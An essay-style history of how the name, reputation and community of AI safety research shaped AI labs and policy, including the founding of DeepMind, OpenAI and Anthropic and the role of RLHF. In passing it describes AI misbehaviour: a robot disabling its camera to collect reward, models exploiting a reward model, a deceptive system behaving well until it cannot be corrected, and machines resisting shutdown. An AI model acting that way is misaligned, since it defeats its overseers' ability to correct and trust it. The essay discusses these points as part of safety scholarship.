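# Side-effects of AI safety research that come from its name, reputation and community

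## What "AI safety" names, and what counts as a side-effect of the name

AI safety is the field of research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence systems. It covers problems ranging from making image classifiers reliable on unfamiliar photographs to keeping human control of machines more capable than people. The term often refers only to work on catastrophe: mass casualties, a permanent loss of human control, or extinction. A loose community of researchers, funders, online forums and organisations has formed around this work. Many of its members have ties to effective altruism, a movement focused on finding the most effective ways of doing good, and to the rationalist movement, a network of people interested in reasoning well, many of whom came to AI through blogs and forums.

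AI safety research affects the world through its findings, but it can also have effects through its name and the community it comes from. A legislator may think better of an AI company because it employs safety researchers, without reading anything they have written. A computer scientist may avoid a topic because of who else works on it. Some critics, including members of the community, think such effects do enough harm to count against the research itself. They say the field makes a race to build powerful AI look responsible, turns politicians against the subject, or keeps other scientists away. Judging these criticisms requires knowing what the name "AI safety" covers, which has changed more than once.

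### Where the words came from

People worried about advanced AI before the term "AI safety" existed. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) begins its history with early speculation such as I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which a machine able to design better machines leaves human intelligence far behind. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to build such a machine safely, and he wrote about "Friendly AI". The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The subject had a poor reputation for much of this time. The astronomer Martin Rees, who himself worried about the survival of civilisation, placed two leading writers on runaway machine intelligence at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or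 past it, and compared their expectations to the Christian belief in the Rapture.

"AI safety" was a more sober name. David Krueger writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people adopted it around 2015. Krueger sees this as an effort to make concern about extinction legitimate by broadening it to include ordinary engineering problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This is an insider's recollection, since Krueger is an AI researcher, a long-standing member of the community and a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute.

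Krueger's example of the broadening is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), whose six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It illustrates most of its points with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because doing so is faster, or switch off its camera if its designers reward it for seeing no mess. *Concrete Problems* acknowledges that public discussion had dwelt on superintelligent machines, but argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively.

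That fits Krueger's account, though it doesn't establish a motive. Amodei and colleagues chose their framing on the scientific grounds that talk of extreme scenarios tends to be speculative and imprecise, while the problems they listed were ready for experiments. They also expected these problems to matter more as systems grew more capable. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, connect several of the problems to the older literature, relating the broken vase to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. The framing could have been both better science and better public relations.

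It half worked as public relations. Krueger recalls that Yarin Gal, the British institute's other research director, used the title "AI safety researcher" but not "AI existential safety" researcher. People worried about extinction had popularised the longer phrase to undo the dilution of "AI safety", which they had found useful a few years before. "Alignment" has a similar history. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger's companion essay, the word first meant the hard technical problem of building a system whose goals match one's own so well that one can safely delegate to it. After OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks but did not reliably follow instructions, researchers began to use "alignment" for the work of getting language models to do what people want. One researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".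 Krueger remarks that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. They argue that "safety" in AI has since spread sideways to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction, and downwards to milder harms, such as damage to users' emotional wellbeing. Extinction is therefore a late addition in their history, whereas Krueger's history starts with it. The two are compatible, because Fearnley and Habli follow a concept that engineers had long used, while Krueger follows a community in search of a name. But Fearnley and Habli see the cause mainly in the technology, which can now do kinds of harm that older machines could not, and Krueger sees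 it mainly in strategy.

### What the words cover now

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose what they call the Safety Conception: a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes both work on biased hiring software and work on machines that resist being switched off. Many researchers would agree with it if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the same researchers usually apply a narrower one. To describe this, they borrow a distinction from philosophy between people's *manifest* concept, which is the one they think they are using, and their *operative* concept, which determines the cases they include.

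They cite a well-known research agenda that defines safety work as making machine learning more beneficial "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". They also cite the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, which gives the danger to civilisation from misaligned AI as the first reason it exists. Their third source is an introductory guide that uses "AI safety" interchangeably with "AGI safety", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a machine as capable as a person at every kind of task. A few quotations can't show how common the narrow usage is, but these come from places where the community describes itself to newcomers.

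Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by vocabulary. Of these, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms, and 609 used both. When they mapped who had written papers with whom, 83 per cent of the links joined people in the same category. The separation is only partial, though, since about half of the authors with at least two papers in the collection had used both vocabularies at some point. Co-authorship data also can't show how much of the separation is due to labels and how much to training and interests.

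Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about where the boundary of "AI safety" lies because it affects which projects funders support and which experts governments consult. If "AI safety" means preventing catastrophe, a specialist in surveillance may not be invited to a meeting on AI safety policy. They would rather have every project compete on how much harm it is likely to prevent, without favoring work on catastrophe from the start.

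AI companies use the words even more broadly. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which they found by searching for "safety" and related words such as "trust" and "responsibility". The topics included toxic language, terrorists with biological weapons, and a promise to business customers not to train models on their data by default. The companies wrote at length about responsibility, which they divided among themselves, users and governments, but said little about who would be accountable for harm that had already happened.

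The name "AI safety" now covers three different aims. The first is to prevent catastrophe, which was the community's founding concern. The second is to prevent everyday harms such as discrimination or bad medical advice, which was added as AI safety broadened in the mid-2010s and AI products spread. The third is to protect a company's image. Once companies offered chatbots and image generators to the public, they needed rules about obscenity, insults and pictures of real people. They called these rules safety measures too, although a rule against swearing mostly protects the company from embarrassment. The aims also overlap for a technical reason. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a language model learns both hate speech and bomb-making instructions from the text it is trained on. Developers also use much the same training to make a model refuse both.

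Because the term is ambiguous, a company that filters out insults can get some of the credit that belongs to work on preventing catastrophe. A user whose harmless request is refused may conclude that "AI safety" means prudishness, and apply that opinion to researchers who have never worked on content rules. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two legal texts that treat safety differently, so a model could satisfy either one without satisfying the other. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination as a safety matter, while SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is about mass casualties and major financial damage.

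A vague term can also be useful. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on exactly what it means. President Biden's executive order on AI put civil rights, jobs and biosecurity under one heading, and a narrower word probably couldn't hold that coalition together. But the word may come to commit nobody to anything. After the international AI summit of 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained, in a comment quoted by Fearnley and Habli, that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

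Five groups appear again and again in disputes over the name:

- Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
- Independent safety groups do research outside those companies, often on grants; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute has called itself since 2012, is one of the oldest.
- Pause campaigners want a halt to the development of more powerful systems, at least until someone can show that it is safe to go on.
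- AI ethics scholars study harms that AI systems already do, such as discrimination and surveillance, and ask who bears them.
- Opponents of regulation, among them investors, executives and politicians, argue that safety rules would slow innovation or help foreign rivals.

Outsiders often confuse these groups. Krueger jokes that ethics scholars mistake safety people for accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, and that accelerationists mistake safety people for ethics scholars.

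### Side-effects of a name

Economists use the word *externality* for a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Bees kept for honey also pollinate the neighbours' apple trees and occasionally sting a neighbour's child. Neither the apples nor the stings appear in the beekeeper's accounts, so neither has much influence on how many hives there are. Amodei and colleagues applied the idea to their robot, arguing that designers should worry about harm to other people's interests and need not prevent side-effects that everyone likes.

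Research also has externalities. Suppose a frontier lab's alignment team publishes a paper on a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity and flags answers that are probably false. The paper has *direct value* if it achieves its intended results, such as helping hospitals catch false answers before anyone acts on them and teaching other researchers something about how models come to mislead people.

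The lab's product team also reads the paper and starts rewarding the model, during training, for answers that the probe does not flag. The model becomes more accurate and sells better, and rival companies copy the method. This is *capability spillover*, in which the technical content of safety research makes AI systems more capable. Whether that is bad depends on whether one wants more capable systems sooner.

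*Association effects* are harms or benefits that research has because of its label or community rather than its findings. For example, a newspaper reports that an AI company's alignment team has made a breakthrough. An official who was considering requiring outside tests sees the headline and decides that the company is already handling the problem. A student who had planned a career in medical statistics applies for a job at the company's lab instead. A psychologist who has studied lying for twenty years notices the word "alignment", associates it with talk of extinction, and doesn't open the team's paper.

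We can separate association effects from the paper's other effects by imagining that a university statistics department had published the same paper under the title "Detecting errors in language models". The probe would work just as well, and the product team could still train on it. But the official would have no reason to feel reassured about the company, the student would probably never hear of the paper, and the psychologist might well read it. The association effect is the difference between what happens in the two cases.

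Real cases are harder to classify. If the psychologist would have improved the probe, the label has prevented a finding, and this counts as an association effect even though what was lost is knowledge. Reassurance can also come from a paper's content. An official who reads the paper closely and concludes that false answers are easier to catch than expected is responding to a result, and would have done so under any title. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, similarly remarks in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* that alignment research will shape policy partly through how tractable the problem looks. This indirect effect of the research may be harmful, but it doesn't depend on the name.

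### How association could act

The name "AI safety" has its most direct side-effects on recruiting and funding, since a good reputation attracts people and money. Remmelt, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that 80,000 Hours, a careers service popular with effective altruists, advertised jobs that help the labs grow commercially and presented Anthropic to its readers as a safety company. If the complaint is right, some people who set out to reduce the danger end up speeding up the companies they were worried about. A good reputation also helps fill jobs that would otherwise stay empty. Burden et al. credit the attention that *Superintelligence* attracted with helping to bring talent and money into a field that had very little of either.

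*Legitimation* means making an activity look acceptable to people who could object to it. De and colleagues argue that companies' writing on safety does this by presenting the firms as indispensable guardians of a technology they are racing to build, each afraid that a rival will build it first. When there is less substance to the safety work than it appears, critics call it "safetywashing". Concern about AI risk can also gain legitimacy, and according to Krueger the term "AI safety" was meant to help it do so from the start. A government that sets up an institute to test AI models has accepted part of the case for that concern.

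The name can also change *public attention*. Warnings of extinction may distract from present harms, or frighten people without telling them what to do. Fortune (2026), in a commentary comparing AI companies with airlines, argued that a company that voices fears about itself encourages others to share them. In its view, the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were effective with engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors, who would arguably have trusted his motives anyway. An analogy with airlines is weak evidence about AI, and a warning could equally bring attention to a neglected danger.

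*Shared blame* arises because outsiders seldom tell the members of a group apart, so one person's scandal or one company's irritating product lowers the standing of everyone with the same label. Karnofsky suggests that a person could do net harm just by working in safety and "being annoying". Credit is shared in the same way, so a newcomer may get a hearing because of the reputation earlier researchers earned.

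The last side-effect is the *exclusion of outsiders*. A field with a strong identity can put off people who don't share it, and so lose their methods and objections. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) summarises criticism that ties to effective altruism and rationalism made AI safety ideologically uniform and shut out other voices. A close community also has advantages for a young field, since its members trust one another and can work for years on a question that their colleagues elsewhere find odd. The paper reports that the field has broadened in response to its critics and now includes work on AI governance and on system safety, the branch of engineering that studies how whole organisations fail, not just their machines.

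## How the safety community helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Trust within the AI safety community can help people start companies together as well as do research. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had founders who thought that machines more capable than humans might be catastrophic, and each got early money, introductions or staff through the community. If these labs have brought dangerous AI closer, their existence is probably the community's largest side-effect.

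In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up AGI. The philosopher Émile Torres quotes the post in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable discussion, and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. He was partly teasing, since Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone.

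### DeepMind

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, was looking for money to build AGI with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. He later recalled that finding it was "very hard". Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), an essay by an angel investor, argues that refusing was reasonable because the company had no product.

Legg had contributed to a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2001. To find a more sympathetic audience, he took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky had founded with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. According to *Book Review*, millicosm's summary of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history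 based on more than 80 interviews, also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction to Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to talk about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million, and became DeepMind's first major investor. Torres gives the sum as $1.85 million.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded of the danger, invested soon afterwards. He has said that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, a smaller part than people sometimes suggest. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" and hoped to steer AI companies towards safety, but he now thinks the plan failed.

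Hassabis also met Elon Musk through Thiel's circle, at a conference held by Thiel's fund about two years after the first investment. Over lunch at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, Musk described Mars as a refuge from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines could follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and according to Time's *The Control Key* (2023) he put $5 million into DeepMind to keep an eye on it.

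### OpenAI

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million, after Musk had tried to buy it. Musk came to fear what Google would do with DeepMind, partly because of an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Page looked forward to a world in which many kinds of intelligence competed and the best won, and he called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. Metz and colleagues place the argument at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, a few weeks before the dinner with Altman that led to OpenAI. Fortune (2023), following Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, places it at a birthday party in 2013. If Isaacson is right, the argument happened too early to have immediately triggered OpenAI's founding, though it could still have started Musk's distrust.

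Musk and Altman founded OpenAI with several researchers at the end of 2015. That August, Musk had hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX. According to a *Book review* of Mallaby's history on the forum LessWrong, Hassabis felt that Musk and another guest, the investor Reid Hoffman, had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them to set up a rival. Altman had his own reasons for founding OpenAI, having written earlier in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

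The safety community was divided about founding such labs. According to a recollection on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, people worried about AI were discussing the idea at the time, but the most careful thinkers opposed it. According to the same recollection, OpenAI began by asking AI-risk charities for donations, and in 2015 hardly anyone expected AI to make a profit.

The best-known donation came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the funder expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Open Philanthropy wanted a say in OpenAI's approach to safety. It also intended an association effect, because it thought that involvement with a leading lab would raise the "profile and legitimacy"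 of work on AI risk.

In the same document, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also mentioned a general worry that people might hold a funder responsible for what an organisation did if the funder provided most of its budget, but it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding. Critics have still held Open Philanthropy responsible for what OpenAI did.

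### Anthropic

Musk tried to take control of OpenAI, failed, and left in early 2018. OpenAI then needed money quickly, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, who led the work on GPT-3, thought the deal was making OpenAI too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that he and others asked the board to remove Altman, and left when that failed.

AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that the two Amodeis and at least nine colleagues had left OpenAI. Tallinn led the first funding round, contributing $25 million by Torres's account. The other investors Anthropic listed included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to effective altruist causes, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange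 FTX and another large donor to effective altruism, led a second round of $580 million in 2022. Amazon followed with $4 billion and Google with $2 billion in 2023.

### The charge and the reply

Torres concludes from this history that without the "doomers" there would probably be no race to AGI, and that governments should stop listening to the movements that started it. Some people inside the community make a similar charge. In March 2026 a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) published *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Capacity-building means drawing people into the field through courses, conferences, student groups and careers advice. One reader replied that the three labs were, loosely speaking, results of such work. If you count them, the reader wrote, capacity-building "has probably been strongly net negative to date".

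Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this was plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who defines the community's influence broadly enough to blame it for the labs must also credit it with everything else that definition covers. That includes a long public record of taking the danger seriously for unselfish reasons, and a body of thought that people now turn to for guidance on what to do about AI. Habryka suggested that these might outweigh the harm from acceleration. The grant-maker agreed, and doubted that the acceleration had been large. In this view, a world without the community would have faced the same risks with less understanding and little extra time to prepare. The grant-maker is not a neutral judge, since their team gave away more than $150 million for capacity-building in 2025.

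Habryka's rule seems right for judging the community as a whole, but it is less useful for judging any one thing the community did, because the good and bad parts can often be separated. For example, Yudkowsky could have written all his essays without introducing anyone to Thiel, and Open Philanthropy could have spent its $30 million on university research instead. The community's benefits also need the same scrutiny as its harms. If ChatGPT would have alarmed governments anyway, the community can take credit only for their being alarmed sooner or better informed.

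Another defence is that someone would have built such labs anyway, and that it matters who did. Karnofsky argued in a 2023 interview that OpenAI was probably more concerned about the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He also accepted that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. Some later evidence supports him. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a critical essay from 2026, henryaj notes that the heads of nearly all the frontier labs now call for an agreement to slow or pause development. Executives who had never met the safety community might not have done so, though they might also not have started so early.

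### How much sooner

Thiel's investment was arguably important because so many others had refused. Without its first two million dollars DeepMind might never have existed, and in 2010 Hassabis had few other places to look for the money. But large companies were soon competing for AI researchers. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, published a striking result in image recognition with two graduate students, and the three of them auctioned themselves. Baidu, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind all bid, though DeepMind dropped out early. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, with offers still rising, because the three wanted to work for Google. Baidu, Microsoft and Google did not need Yudkowsky to persuade them that AI was worth paying for. According to the review of Mallaby's book, Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind by the end of that year because it had become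 too expensive and too mainstream for him. The introduction to Thiel therefore made the most difference for about two years, from 2010 to 2012.

DeepMind was also not the main route to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. It fell behind around 2019 because it underestimated the gains from making models bigger. Much of what went into GPT came from outside the safety community. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that GPT uses, in 2017. Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's two students, came to OpenAI from Google. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, an essay that blames Amodei's group for scaling up GPT, notes that his co-lead Alec Radford had made no public commitment to safety work.

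Fewer people were willing to spend heavily on one very large model. Here henryaj has the best evidence for the charge, from the journalist Karen Hao's account of GPT-3. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand specialised chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them to train a single language model. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some preferred to go more gradually. Amodei got his way, and because he had to overrule sceptics, it is much easier to believe that he changed events. Still, henryaj admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise, and a success by Google or a less cautious company could have made the same point a year or two later.

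Having several labs may have sped things up further. Mallaby reports that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in late 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Google then hurried to launch its own chatbot. If Mallaby is right, rivalry between two companies with roots in the safety community set off the public race, though the rumour at most brought forward the release of a product that already worked.

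Hardly anyone has estimated the size of these effects. The clearest attempt is by Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist at Redwood Research, an independent safety group. In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to*, Remmelt (2023) asked readers what the community's money had done. Greenblatt guessed that people with effective altruist motives working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He gave no calculation and said his estimate was higher than those of most people he talked to. He thought Open Philanthropy's money had contributed very little to this speedup, and that most of those people weren't at OpenAI because of the grant. He considered the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made, because of the influence that came with the board seat.

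OpenAI was more than a year old when the grant arrived, which supports his view of the money. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who had looked through correspondence from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". The commenter thought the most likely difference without it was that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and become a business before 2019.

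Another participant replied that a grant can matter without being decisive. Imagine that research is like drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model impressive enough to bring in big investors. If OpenAI could already afford *k* draws, thirty more would raise its chance of success by

0.99^*k* × (1 − 0.99^30).

With no other money, that is 26 percentage points. With $100 million already raised it is nearly 10 points, and with $1 billion it is about a thousandth of a point. OpenAI's founders had promised up to $1 billion, but then Musk left and the company was soon urgently looking for money, so the realistic figure lies between the extremes. A participant who had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, rejected the whole picture, saying that investors there had paid for a good story and a series of smaller successes rather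 than waiting for one winning ball.

The more uncertain steps there are between an event and a result, the less of the result can be attributed to that event, though it is easy to tell the story as if every step had been certain. Suppose there was a 50% chance that DeepMind would not have started without Yudkowsky's introduction, a 50% chance that OpenAI would not have started without DeepMind, and a 50% chance that large language models would have come two years later without OpenAI. With these invented odds, the introduction sped up large language models by three months on average. The community's total effect would be larger, because it also influenced OpenAI in other ways, such as through Altman's reading and Amodei's recruitment.

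### The friendships and the ideas

The community's presence at each founding is weaker evidence of its influence than it seems. In 2010 few people took AGI seriously, and those who did tended to meet on the same mailing lists and at the same conferences. Legg would probably have turned up there even if the community had no influence on him. To show that the community caused something, one needs a case where contact with it changed what a person did, and some reason to think that nothing else would have changed it.

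Musk's lunch with Hassabis is a good candidate for a side-effect of the safety community, since he heard an argument he had not considered and invested in DeepMind to watch the company. But the argument itself persuaded him, and he might have found it in a book. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out two years later, and stories about machines that turn on people are much older. Tallinn was similarly persuaded by blog posts. Both men were moved by the idea that AGI was possible and dangerous, which is hard to spread as a warning without also spreading it as an ambition.

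Yudkowsky could introduce DeepMind's founders to Thiel because he and Thiel had founded a conference together. Thiel had less reason to listen to a stranger. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI also relied on personal ties, and on its belief that OpenAI's leaders shared its values. Anthropic's founders had worked together and turned to funders who already trusted them. By 2021, though, GPT-3 had been public for a year and Microsoft had shown what a large company would pay for such work. A group with the same record but no ties to the community could probably have raised money too, perhaps from investors who asked for more control.

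Shared identity seems to have mattered most in recruitment, as Greenblatt's guess implies. In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or might do so, what had shaped their careers. Some worked at AI labs. A quarter put a university group among their four main influences, a fifth named 80,000 Hours, and 11 per cent named Yudkowsky's writing. The funder had found many of these people through organisations it paid for, so the figures probably overstate those organisations' influence. Even so, meeting other people appears to have influenced careers at least as much as reading did.

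Recruits may end up working on safety or on making AI more capable, and the 2026 debate turned to which they now do. A commenter from MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, reported that its alumni held eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. The same commenter thought that one new safety researcher might make up for the harm of as many as a hundred new capabilities researchers. Another objected that some of the work counted as safety only makes present models behave better, which speeds up their development without solving the safety problem for much more powerful ones. The grant-maker expected new recruits to accelerate AI only slightly, if at all, because so much money and talent now flows into the field from elsewhere. Habryka supports programmes that help others understand what is happening, and opposes those that mostly supply staff to organisations with an incentive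 to build more powerful AI.

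## Training from human feedback: alignment research that improved products

The argument about which research counts as safety work predates the 2026 debate. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Researchers who worried about AGI developed much of it, hoping to make AI systems do what people want. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Critics say that too few people objected to this because the work was called "alignment". Defenders answer that product teams would soon have found the same technique or an equally good one.

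### How the method works

A language model first learns from a vast amount of writing to continue any passage plausibly, which doesn't make it a good assistant. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more quiz questions, because web pages often list them together. Developers can improve on this with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. But good answers take time to write, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could write themselves.

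RLHF makes use of that. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a paid labeller chooses the best. After collecting thousands of such choices, the developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict them. It gives every answer a score, *r*. In the usual set-up, the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

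If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

The language model then practises. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, so training maximises

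r − β × drift,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the language model tends to find odd answers that the reward model overrates. The penalty can't fix a deeper problem, which is that labellers reward what looks good to them. A confident mistake that they fail to notice gets a high score too.

### From a backflip to ChatGPT

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. About 900 human comparisons were enough. Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021).

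Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021, wrote a critical history of what followed, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). He explains that RLHF was supposed to be a first step. Around 2018, Christiano, Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI and Jan Leike at DeepMind each had a proposal for *scalable oversight*, meaning ways for people to supervise AI on work too difficult for them to check alone. Irving proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Ngo thinks the engineering soon became disconnected from these ideas.

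Language models at the time could not follow instructions reliably. Irving told Mallaby, DeepMind's historian, that his group struggled with this for a while: "Then we were like, OK, let's just make the language models stronger." Amodei similarly told Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. So a difficulty in alignment research became a reason to build bigger models. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI and Irving supported it.

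OpenAI applied RLHF to a series of language models, ending with InstructGPT in early 2022. Meanwhile John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had been at OpenAI from the start, was working on WebGPT, a model that could look things up on the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, on the grounds that a model able to check facts would be more honest. This framing apparently attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. A researcher on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". It inherited much of WebGPT's code and used techniques from InstructGPT.

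DeepMind also adopted training from human feedback, by a similar route. Its leaders had paid little attention to language models until Irving moved there from OpenAI and warned his new colleagues that they were falling behind. In 2020 he and a colleague started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that learned from human feedback. The Sparrow paper's title describes the work as improving the "alignment of dialogue agents". Ngo considers the project important for Gemini, now Google's main family of models. Hassabis had expected learning from human feedback to fail because it seemed too easy, but he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

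*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic's first paper, aimed for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. According to the paper, researchers once had an excuse for not working on alignment directly, because no capable general-purpose systems existed, but large language models had removed this excuse. Ngo objects that Anthropic was building a new assistant, a forerunner of Claude, in order to have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer. He also dislikes the use of "harmless", which in Anthropic's early examples covered gender bias and opinions on gay marriage. He thinks this put political control over what models say under the heading of alignment.

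### How much difference RLHF made

OpenAI's best-known evidence for RLHF is that its labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. By this measure, the extra training improved answers more than making the model over a hundred times larger did.

However, the result was based on labellers' preferences, and OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to suit those labellers. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told Ngo that this had probably inflated the result. OpenAI's paper reports similar preferences among labellers who had supplied no training data, but they were also contractors following OpenAI's guidelines. Ngo first wrote that Barnes's point made little difference to his argument. When a reader asked why, he conceded that it could bring the hundredfold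 figure "a long way down".

Christiano (2023) published his defence of RLHF research, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is for people to judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble and perhaps fail completely, since consequences are hard to judge and a deceptive system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But those problems are hard to work on before the simple version exists. Christiano also denied that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment, so his defence did not depend on RLHF being labelled alignment research.

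He thought RLHF had not yet made much commercial difference, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and other tricks could fix the obvious faults. He believed ChatGPT would have had much the same effect with supervised training on good conversations. This baffled Habryka, who thought RLHF was about the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with most of that.

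Habryka's comparison leaves out that ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model than GPT-3, had a simple chat window and was free. Ngo sides with Habryka and cites the InstructGPT result against Christiano, but he seems to misread it. He assumes the 175-billion-parameter model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which case reinforcement learning would explain the whole gap. In OpenAI's paper, "GPT-3" means the model without that training. The result therefore doesn't measure how much RLHF adds to imitation, which is what Christiano and Habryka disagreed about. At equal size, the labellers did prefer models trained with RLHF to those with supervised training alone, but by a smaller margin than they preferred them to plain GPT-3.

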